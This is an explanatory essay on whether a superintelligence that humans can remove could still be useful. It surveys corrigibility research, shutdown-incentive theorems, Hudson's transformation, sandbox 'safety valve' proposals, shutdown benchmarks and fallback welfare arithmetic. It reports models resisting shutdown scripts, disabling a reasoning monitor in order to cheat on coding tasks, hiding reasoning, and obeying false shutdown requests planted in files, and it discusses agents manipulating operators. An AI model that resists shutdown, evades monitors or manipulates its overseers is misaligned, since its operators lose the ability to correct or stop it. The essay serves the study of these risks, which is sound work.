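# Can a superintelligence that humans must be able to remove still be useful?

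## What a removability requirement asks for

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes systems that could work hundreds of times faster than people, hold far more in mind at once, and replace whole companies or nations as well as individual workers. Removability means that humans can in practice stop, withdraw or replace an AI system with losses they can bear. Some proposals make this a requirement, so that nobody may let a superintelligence act in the world unless people keep the power to remove it. Critics argue that the requirement rules out nearly everything that would make a superintelligence worth having. How far they are right depends on the kind of system and on what removal involves.

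In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible systems by how they act. An oracle only answers questions, and Bostrom's small-scale example is the pocket calculator. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. Bostrom also discussed tools, which pursue no lasting goals of their own. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compared genies to industrial robots and gave automated trading systems as a modest present-day version of sovereigns.

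The form matters because it determines what a shutdown interrupts. An oracle sits idle between questions and a genie between commands, so people have natural moments to stop using them, which a sovereign doesn't offer. But Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns, and that each form could more or less imitate the others. For example, a genie commanded to "keep the power grid running" is effectively a sovereign, because the command has no end point.

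### Why people want a way out

The system's goals may be wrong. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that as designers give AI systems more complex goals, the designers become less likely to specify those goals perfectly on the first try. Simple systems already satisfy the letter of a goal in ways nobody intended. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used genetic algorithms to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up such signals from nearby computers.

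When programmers find a fault like this in ordinary software, they stop the program and fix it. Soares and colleagues doubted that they could go on doing so with machines that match or surpass human general intelligence. An AI that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping the goal unchanged, so it has an incentive to prevent both shutdown and repair, even if it understands that its designers meant something else. In their example, an AI has the goal of maximising people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers plan to voice their dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The AI would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

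People disagree about how closely real systems will follow this logic. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an AI may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and that staying switched on can serve one goal without serving the whole set. In the most comprehensive experiment so far, which Thorstad also discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. All these models are now out of date,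 the task was harmless, and unclear instructions probably explain a good part of the result. Still, the models could get past a shutdown script, and small changes in wording determined whether they did.

A developer who believes the system's goals are right can also be mistaken. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and knows of no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In a November 2026 letter that the prime minister read to a committee of MPs, the institute added that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this (transcript in Byrne (2026),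 *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Such uncertainty is a reason to want a way to remove the system, since a developer who could prove the system safe would have less need of one.

Even if the goals are right and the developer knows it, people may still change their minds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts the ability to keep resetting those goals as part of it. By that definition, a society that could never revise the instructions it gave an AI in 2030 would have lost control, even if the AI followed those instructions exactly.

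Not everyone expects people to always be able to change an AI's instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, once wrote that a time must come when the programmers make their last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the remark and disagrees, arguing that there should be an "undo" button if putting AI in control turns out badly. Aguirre accepts that sovereign systems might be built some day, but calls the choice to build them irreversible and wants humanity as a whole to make it deliberately.

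### Corrigibility and meaningful control

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept or assist correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares and colleagues set out four things that a corrigible system must do at the least:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
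4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible too.

The later items close loopholes in the first. Without the ban on manipulation, a system could obey its shutdown button but talk everyone out of pressing it. It could also switch off on request but leave behind a successor with no button, which the clause about new systems rules out. Soares and colleagues also wanted the system to have no incentive to resist. They thought it unwise to rely on its lacking the means, because a machine smarter than its designers might find them. In 2015 they knew of no design that satisfied all their conditions.

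Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) defines "meaningful human control" as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit what it may do, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre doubts that humans could have this much control over a superintelligence if AI development continues on its present course, and allows only that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory allow it.

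The two lists overlap but are not identical. If a system fights every attempt to switch it off but always loses, its owners have emergency shutdown even though the system is not corrigible. A system that cooperates but whose reasoning nobody can follow may be perfectly corrigible and still fall short on comprehensibility.

Neither list covers what happens to people once the system has stopped. Soares and colleagues came closest. In their formal model, they assume that the programmers can already specify a proper shutdown, but they concede in a footnote that this is unrealistic because defining safe shutdown behaviour is itself a difficult problem.

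### What "removable" can mean

That omission matters because "removability" can mean three different things: the AI accepts being stopped, people can cope with the AI being stopped, and people can undo what the AI has done.

Suppose an AI runs a national power grid and switches itself off whenever an operator asks. If the engineers who used to balance the load have retired and nobody has replaced them, shutting it down would cause a blackout, so the operators never ask. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. On a website that accompanies *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre applies this worry to a whole society. He writes that AI may one day be no easier to turn off than social media or the internet, which has no will to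 survive but is hard to turn off because people have built so much on it. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that the disruption AI causes can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. Carey and Everitt's "caution condition" (2023) is one attempt to define precisely a shutdown that people could bear. It requires that shutting an AI down not leave people below a chosen level of welfare.

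An AI might design an insect to wipe out malaria, oversee its release and then wait for further orders. Nobody would depend on the AI from day to day, and switching it off would disrupt nothing. But the insects would keep breeding, and if they turned out to damage crops, switching off the AI would not stop them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and that such remedies may not exist where an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible.

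It also matters who does the removing. Soares and colleagues wrote about programmers, while most political statements speak of humans or humanity. Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to some person or group. A company might be able to withdraw its system and lose little, while the country that relies on the system has no say and bears most of the loss.

### Who asks for such control now

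On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails, which Britain hopes to write into a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. One is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The guardrails bear on whether an AI accepts a stop, but they don't cover keeping a stop bearable or undoing what an AI has done before anyone steps in.

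The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further. It followed a scientific meeting in Singapore in May. A companion report on AI agents sets out a principle of interruptibility, under which human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs must be ready to undo its effects as well as halt it. One engineering idea is an "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit.

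The principle suits actions inside a computer system, where a record of the earlier state often exists. The companion report acknowledges that some actions may be irreversible. A superintelligence also raises two problems at once that the report does not address: agents that work exactly as their engineers intended and still pursue misaligned goals, and the safe retirement of agents, which the report leaves to future research.

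### The dilemma

Taken together, a bearable stop and reversible effects seem to leave little room for usefulness. Take a crude index of how well off a society is, and say it would stand at 100 if nobody had ever deployed the AI. With the AI it stands at 150. People then withdraw the AI and drop to 110, because they keep some of what it produced. The benefit was 50. Of that they have lost 40 and kept 10. In general:

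benefit of the AI = loss on removal + what remains after removal

For the benefit to be large, either the loss on removal or the part that remains afterward must be large. If the loss is large, people may be unable to bear to switch the AI off. If a great deal remains, the AI has changed the world in a way that switching it off does not reverse. If people insist on undoing everything, nothing remains and they lose the entire benefit on removal.

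A defender of the requirement can reply that life at 100 was tolerable and that people could go back to it. The critics' strongest response is that the old 100 will no longer be available. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a superintelligence governs alongside human institutions and accepts constraints it could overcome. Its routine work still gradually displaces human government, without anyone seizing power, as people see it perform better on one problem after another. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, retells Aguirre's analogy of a chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. Eight hours of sleep for the executive are 400 hours for the staff, or ten ordinary working weeks. The staff mean well, but they find ways to route decisions around a boss who is nearly always absent. These are arguments by analogy, and a government or firm with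 enough foresight might maintain its old skills. But doing so costs money every year, and the case for paying gets weaker each year that the AI performs well.

If the skills lapse for two decades, withdrawing the AI may take the society to 60 instead of 100. People would then lose 90 by removing an AI whose whole benefit was 50, even if it switched itself off as soon as they asked. People can still remove the AI easily only if it has changed little for them.

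## How much usefulness an AI loses by accepting shutdown

Suppose an AI has to meet only the first part of the requirement, which is to accept being stopped or changed. Whether this makes it less useful depends on why an AI would resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) shows the reason with a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a target tile. On the way, it must step on a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables these requests.

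### Why most goals reward resistance

Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button reduces that value by c = 1, and a shutdown request comes half the time. If the agent can refuse requests, it does best by walking straight to the target and refusing, which is worth 10. If its designers forbid refusal, walking straight is worth only 5, because half the runs end early. Pressing the button first, which disables the switch, is worth 9, so the agent does that. It would do the same for any c below 5.

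The designers could lift the ban and reward the agent for shutting down. But if the reward is below 10, the agent still gains more by refusing, and if it is well above 10, the agent steps back and forth on the tile until a request comes. Combining the ban with a reward of 9 would work, but only because the world is small enough for the designers to calculate exactly how much finishing is worth. They also can't rely on penalising use of the button. As Hudson points out, a real environment has too many ways of blocking a request for anyone to list, and the AI may notice some that people missed.

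Thornley (2024) proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under some conditions that look innocuous, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about the future, the more it will sacrifice. Suppose an agent earns one unit a day and faces permanent shutdown tonight. If it values each day at 90% of the day before, the future it would lose is worth 9 units to it. At 99%, that future is worth 99 units. Designers could weaken the incentive by making the agent impatient, but that would make it worse at long projects.

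All this assumes that the agent has a particular goal. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), considered which goals training is likely to produce. If a reward function favours shutting down in a situation that never came up in training, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can revisit gives another function that also fits the training data. The agent can receive the reward for shutting down only once but the reward for the other state repeatedly, so a patient enough agent with the swapped rewards avoids shutdown. With many such states to swap, most of the candidate goals favour staying on.

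The step from "most candidate goals" to "probably this agent" is weak because it requires every goal that fits the training data to be equally likely, which Thorstad finds implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson about albino snakes, and current models also apply what they have learned to new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues on similar grounds, because what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave with the values it has. The incentive clearly exists in the grid, but finding out how many trained systems have it requires empirical evidence.

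### Hudson's transformation

Hudson's method removes the incentive without making the agent impatient in practice. It takes a goal, defined as a reward function and a rate of discounting the future, and rebuilds it in four steps.

1. **Make the goal myopic.** The agent now cares only about the reward for its next action. But that reward is a forecast of everything the original goal would yield if the agent took the action and then carried on as well as possible. An agent that chases this reward still behaves as if it planned ahead. This step doesn't solve the problem alone, because the forecast for pressing the button is still high.
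2. **Let the agent refuse for free.** Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses requests and one that accepts them. Since refusing costs nothing, a detour to prevent requests is a waste.
3. **Reward the agent as if it had refused.** Whichever version it picks, it receives the forecast for the version that refuses. Accepting therefore loses it nothing.
4. **Add a small bonus for accepting.** The bonus, written δ, breaks the tie.

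The new reward for an action is the forecast, under the original goal, for taking that action and refusing shutdown. If the agent accepts shutdown, δ is added to that reward. With δ = 0.5, the values in the small game change as follows.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight, accept | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
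| Press button first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The worst plan has become the best one. The agent walks straight to the target and stops if asked.

Hudson's Theorem 1 (Theorem 3.1 in the 2026 version) generalises this to any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. This excludes, for instance, an AI whose goal includes staying loyal to its present goal. For all other goals, the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that a guarantee that the goal would survive every official update would never change which actions are best. Until the first request arrives, the transformed agent also does exactly as well by the original goal's standard as an agent that pursues the original goal directly. This equal performance holds only if the results of an action depend on the action and not on the goal behind it. Hudson expects any violation of this condition to favour the transformed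 agent, since people are likely to cooperate more with an AI that accepts correction. Hudson also shows that no other corrigible goal can perform better.

If an agent loses nothing by blocking a request, the transformed goal gives it no strict reason not to, so the engineers must make sure that every way of interfering makes the agent lose at least a little. The method also gives the agent a working means of refusal, which an agent that learned the original goal instead of the transformed one would use.

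The forecasts in step 3 assume that the agent carries on, so it plans as though nobody will ever stop it. An agent replacing a hospital's power supply would stop on request, but it would have no special reason to keep the old supply working in the meantime, so stopping it halfway could leave the hospital without power. Carey and Everitt's caution condition is meant to rule out this kind of harm. In *Human Control* (2023), they also require that people know enough to request shutdown when it would help. Hudson leaves both requirements to whoever writes the original goal.

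### The experiments

Hudson's first experiment extended the small game. The grid had two shutdown tiles. Each triggered 90% of the time and had its own button. One tile represented the official channel, whose requests the agent could refuse, and the other represented an unofficial channel. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial tile, leave the official one alone and obey its requests. Hudson trained five kinds of agent, with 64 training runs for each.

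With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted an official shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the maximum of 90%. Ordinary agents accepted in 6% of runs, and agents that earned a large reward for shutting down accepted in 9%. Hudson hard-coded another group to accept every official request, but these agents never accepted one. In 62.5% of runs they pressed the button that disabled the official tile, as the arithmetic of the small game predicts. When the official tile was off, the transformed agents reached the target every time.

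The second experiment tested a change of goal. An agent earned a point for every piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agents ignored the supervision and accepted the update in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit the grid held. Ordinary agents accepted it in about 5%. Agents that could not refuse learned to stay away from supervised fruit, and they also picked at least a third less ripe fruit. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

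In grids this small, a modest neural network can learn the forecasts that the method needs. Hudson's only test on language models is harder to interpret. Three models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would stop them if it detected cheating. When the models could turn the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal cut this to 1%, and the models cheated as often as before, so they had not become worse at the task. But the prompt explicitly told them not to disable the monitor, so the result mostly shows that the models follow instructions. Hudson has not yet trained a language model on the transformed goal.

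### Agents that ignore how long they will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of different run lengths, so it chooses as if it couldn't affect how long it will run.

Suppose an agent earns 10 if it runs for one day and 30 if it runs for two. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, it has an 80% chance of running for only one day. Blocking the button reduces its earnings by 5 but raises its chance of running for two days from 20% to 80%. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because doing so raises its average earnings from 14 to 21. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Leaving the button alone earns 10 rather than 5 in a one-day run and 30 rather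 than 25 in a two-day run, so the agent leaves it alone. Within a run of any given length, it can plan as patiently as its designers want, which avoids the trade-off in Thornley's earlier theorem.

Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents on a version of this idea in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). Thorstad argues that the idea imposes a high "safety tax". In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more and brings extra coins within reach. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent built on this idea chooses at random between the short run and the long one, however many coins the long run offers, so the loss has no upper limit. How much this matters depends on what counts as the end of a run. If only a human shutdown counts, the agent gives up the gains from delaying that shutdown, which is what its designers intended. If breakdowns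 count too, it may also neglect its own fuel and repairs.

Hudson objects that the agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. For example, an agent might face a command that fails once in a million times. It can spend its last hour handing over its work, which is worth 5 whatever happens, or preparing for a long future, which is worth 1,000 if it survives and nothing if it stops. An ordinary agent would hand over its work, but an agent that gives short and long futures equal weight would prepare for the long one. Hudson concludes that the approach can reduce performance and still fall short of corrigibility.

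### Making shutdown the goal

If wanting to finish a task makes an AI resist shutdown, designers could make it want shutdown instead. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this earlier proposal. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that limit what it can reach. The outer one is as strong as engineers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any dangerous ability would let the AI break out and reach a shutdown button. For example, the button could be a public web page that switches the AI off as soon as anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to talk people into visiting pages for it, would use this ability to shut itself down. A weaker AI can't reach the button, so it pursues its secondary goal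 of being helpful.

Conitzer acknowledges several problems. The AI might use terrible means to ensure its own shutdown ("blowing up the world" is his example), or first create other AIs to check that the shutdown worked. It might spend its time looking for a way to shut itself down instead of working, though he thinks designers could make giving up the better choice after a short search. It might develop goals that nobody gave it. And each time an AI shut itself down, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the failsafe became meaningless.

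Conitzer also sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI. The proof assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that developers will test an AI with abilities between the two before they build anything stronger, that this AI will press the button at once, and that the developers will then stop building stronger ones. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". Even if they all held, the scheme would limit how capable a useful AI could be. A superintelligence whose abilities its designers considered dangerous would switch itself off before doing any useful work, so an AI would lose far more usefulness under this proposal than under Hudson's.

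### Whether intelligence brings incorrigibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers proposed corrigibility in 2014, doubts that any corrigible design will survive the step to superintelligence. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that solving hard problems means finding unexpected strategies and getting around obstacles. The programmers' safeguards are obstacles too, so the thinking that finds a clever technical solution also finds ways past the safeguards. MIRI therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural". A corrigible AI would have to suspend its problem-solving whenever its programmers tried to correct it, and MIRI considers such an exception fragile. Training may also produce only a rough stand-in for corrigibility, which looks right in tests but fails as the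 AI grows stronger. An AI that has learned from human writing might only be playing the part of a corrigible AI. MIRI expects that trying to build an AI that is both very capable and very corrigible would probably break one property or both.

Hudson's theorem is a partial answer. A transformed agent that searches widely will still discover ways past its safeguards, but each has some downside and no benefit for the agent, so it ranks them below the direct route. It can use its full problem-solving ability, and a better search only makes the ranking more accurate. The theorem does not address the worry about training, because it assumes an agent that already has the transformed goal. Hudson suggests that myopia may be as natural a starting point for a neural network as long-term goals, which also need some training signal before they appear, but does not claim to be certain about what happens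 inside networks.

### How often current models resist

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks and counted how often seven recent models failed to stop. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of those on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. On Terminal-Bench 2, the researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid false shutdown requests in files and data that the models read.

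| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The last column shows a practical drawback of accepting shutdown. Any stranger can stop an AI that obeys every shutdown order it reads, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 false requests. The signature check reduces the conflict because it lets a model be strict with strangers and still obey its operator. It doesn't remove all resistance, since 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after a model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these models gave finishing their work first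 as the reason.

The figures do not clearly support the idea that smarter models resist more. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol failed in at most 0.3% of trials on every set of tasks when they could check the signature. But Hudson found that one of the three models in the coding test tried to hide its reasoning far more often than the other two, and attributed this to its greater capability. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI that manipulated its operators into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score, a gap that matters more for a superintelligence.

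### Stops that people regret, and stops they avoid

Hudson's guarantee about performance holds only until the first shutdown request. After that, how much usefulness an AI loses by obeying depends on whether people were right to ask. If operators mistake a harmless fluctuation for a fault, an obedient AI abandons good work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a human who each know things the other doesn't, and finds that designers may have to trade deference against results. Giving either side more information does not reliably help, because it can make the AI defer either more or less.

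In theory, an AI can accept shutdown and lose little beyond the work that people interrupt by mistake. Nobody has shown that training would give a superintelligence the goal this requires, and the experiments so far have used small grid environments and models that could do little harm by resisting. Even if an AI obeyed perfectly, people would still have to decide to switch it off, and Conitzer notes that they may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits when they shouldn't. He also describes what could happen if his own proposal worked too well. A powerful AI could spend years failing to find its way out of the inner sandbox, then find the button after people had come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival.

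## When shutting the AI down does no harm

An obedient AI can still stay on indefinitely if its operators never ask it to stop, as with the power-grid AI. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt close this loophole by defining shutdown instructability, a kind of safe shutdown that combines obedience, vigilance and caution.

### The three conditions

The running example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The person is equally likely to value the conversation, which makes it worth 1, or dislike it, which makes it worth −1. Switching the chatbot off is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate the person's decision to leave and can open a new chat window when the person tells it to stop.

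In the general model, H = 0 means the human asks for shutdown. S = 0 means the AI has shut down, along with any other AIs it has created. U is the human's utility, meaning how well things go by their own values, and E[U] is its average over everything uncertain. "U given shutdown" is the utility the human would have if the AI shut down, whether or not it does.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
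|---|---|---|
| Obedience | P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) = 1 | If the human asks for shutdown, the AI shuts down |
| Vigilance | If E[U] < E[U given shutdown], then H = 0 | The human asks whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown |
| Caution | E[U given shutdown] ≥ 0 | On average, shutdown leaves people at or above a neutral level |

The "do" in the first row means the AI must obey even requests that nobody would make in practice, so an AI that would disobey only in some unlikely situation fails this condition. Hudson's method aims to meet it. Vigilance depends on the AI as well as the human, because an AI that lies or withholds information can leave people unaware that they should stop it. The human decides based on the available information and may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

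A chatbot that doesn't manipulate and always obeys is worth 1/2 on average, because the conversation continues only if the person values it. A chatbot that tricks the person into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite is also worth 1/2. But if the person came to care only about obedience, the manipulative chatbot would be worth −1, which is worse than switching it off. This is why Carey and Everitt require obedience as well as good results.

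Switching off a chatbot does the person no harm. But the society in the earlier example had a welfare of 100 before it adopted an AI, and because it has lost its old skills, its welfare would fall to 60 without the AI. Suppose a fault in the AI lowers welfare to 70. People leave it on because 70 is better than 60. They are then 30 points worse off than before they adopted the AI, even though it is obedient and they are vigilant.

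Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a property called non-obstruction. Roughly, this means that people who stay vigilant do at least as well with the AI as they would by shutting it down, however their values change. The faulty AI in the example can pass this test because shutdown is worth less than 70. Caution rules this out by comparing shutdown with a fixed level instead.

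### A guarantee against harm

Their Proposition 6 states that if an AI meets all three conditions, E[U] ≥ 0. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the full proof, which divides the possible circumstances into two groups. Where continuing looks worse than shutdown, the human asks and the AI stops, so people get the shutdown outcome. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Therefore:

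E[U] ≥ E[U given shutdown] ≥ 0

The left-hand inequality comes from obedience and vigilance, and the right-hand one is caution.

An AI that shuts itself down the moment anyone starts it can satisfy all this, because it is always off when the human wants it off and people live as they did before. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a cautious AI that always shuts down counts as beneficial under their definition, and one of their later theorems has to explicitly exclude "indiscriminate shutdown". *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent "fairly safe" but not very useful.

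Usefulness therefore has to be a separate requirement. Thorstad lists it separately, saying that an agent should "pursue goals competently" as well as accept shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so an AI can have either without the other. Nayebi's design gives deference to humans the highest priority and ordinary usefulness the lowest. It guarantees that the average effect on people is no worse than neutral, but only by assuming vigilance and caution.

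The three conditions also allow some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an AI cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. As long as the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant human has no reason to ask for shutdown.

### Where to set the neutral level

The guarantee is only as strong as the neutral level behind it. Carey and Everitt set that level at zero and point out that anyone can shift a utility scale so that zero marks whatever level they require. This is correct mathematically, but it leaves open which level to require. If N is the neutral level on an ordinary welfare scale, caution becomes:

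E[welfare after shutdown] ≥ N

Theories of harm involve the same choice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) says that whether an event harms someone depends heavily on the default it is compared with, and that choosing the default is complicated. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses the customary 20% restaurant tip as its default, so a diner who leaves much less harms the waiter. If the default were no tip, the same small tip would be a benefit.

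For a superintelligence, the lowest plausible choice is a survival floor, which requires that people still have food, water, power and basic order after shutdown. This permits a very useful AI, but also a shutdown that causes an economic depression. Proposition 6 would then guarantee only that average welfare stays above the floor, so an AI could count as "beneficial" even if people would have been much better off without it.

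A more demanding baseline is the world in which people never adopted the AI. They could then try a superintelligence knowing that withdrawing it would, on average, leave them no worse off than in that world, though they might still lose most of what it gave them. Medicine often uses a similar standard, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) suggests measuring the harm a drug does against a placebo.

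The strictest baseline for judging harm is the world with the AI still running, so removing it must leave people no worse off than keeping it would. Either the entire benefit must survive the AI's removal, as a proof or a vaccine design would, or an equally good substitute must be ready. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022) comes close to this standard by requiring financial firms to be able to leave a supplier of critical computing services without disrupting their business. A bank can do this by moving to another supplier. But if only a second superintelligence could replace the first, people could remove either one without harm, but not both.

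Most AI laws don't address whether shutting an AI down would do harm. Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments in *The Law of Stop* and noted that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" but never defines one. Perez found only two proposals that weigh the harm of stopping. One was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which has not become law. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. Neither proposal defines how much disruption would be too much.

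### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Welfare is 100 in a world without the AI. A society can adopt the AI with or without fallback capacity, meaning people, equipment and procedures kept ready to take over if the society withdraws the AI. Keeping them ready lowers welfare by 15 points while the AI runs.

| | Without fallback | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare with the AI running | 180 | 165 |
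| Welfare after removal | 60 | 110 |
| Neutral level: survival floor of 50 | Passes | Passes |
| Neutral level: world without the AI (100) | Fails by 40 | Passes by 10 |
| Neutral level: world with the AI still running | Fails by 120 | Fails by 55 |

The same AI can pass or fail depending on the neutral level. If the standard is the world without the AI, society has to maintain a fallback but still keeps 65 of the 80 points the AI could add. The strictest standard rules out both versions, even though one of them leaves people better off after removal than if they had never had the AI.

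Whether fallback is worth its price depends on p, the chance that people will need to remove the AI. Average welfare is:

without fallback: 180(1 − p) + 60p = 180 − 120p

with fallback: 165(1 − p) + 110p = 165 − 55p

Fallback gives the higher average if 65p is greater than 15, so it breaks even when p is 15/65, or about 23%. In general, the break-even probability is the welfare fallback loses when the AI is not removed, divided by the sum of that loss and the welfare fallback saves when the AI is removed. Here the loss is 15 and the saving is 50.

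| Change to the example | Cost of fallback | Saving on removal | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| Fallback is cheaper | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Fallback is dearer | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Removal without fallback leaves 20 | 15 | 90 | 14% |
| Removal without fallback leaves 90 | 15 | 20 | 43% |

If the chance of needing removal is 10%, the society averages 168 points without fallback and 159.5 with it, so a rule that requires fallback lowers the average by 8.5 points. The argument for requiring fallback anyway is that nobody has a reliable estimate of this chance for a superintelligence, and fallback still works if the estimate is wrong.

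The calculation also assumes that people remove the AI whenever they need to, but without fallback they may not. Suppose a fault reduces welfare to 90. People without fallback tolerate the fault, because removing the AI would leave them at 60. People with fallback remove the AI and get 110. Fallback then saves 20 points instead of 50, and the break-even rises to 43%. If people without fallback delay removal during a worse fault until welfare reaches zero, fallback saves 110 points and the break-even falls to 12%.

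Whether fallback is worthwhile also depends on how long the society would take to recover. Suppose fallback leaves the society 15 points worse off in each year that the AI runs, but 50 points better off in each year between removal and recovery. If recovery takes r years, fallback is worthwhile when the yearly chance of removal exceeds 15/(15 + 50r), which is about 6% for a five-year recovery and 3% for a ten-year one. A society that would recover slowly should therefore maintain fallback even if it thinks removal fairly unlikely in any given year.

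### Who suffers, and in which circumstances

An average of 110 after removal could mean that 90% of people are at 120 and 10% are at 20. If everyone would have been at 100 without the AI, removal passes the test even though 10% of people end up 80 points worse off.

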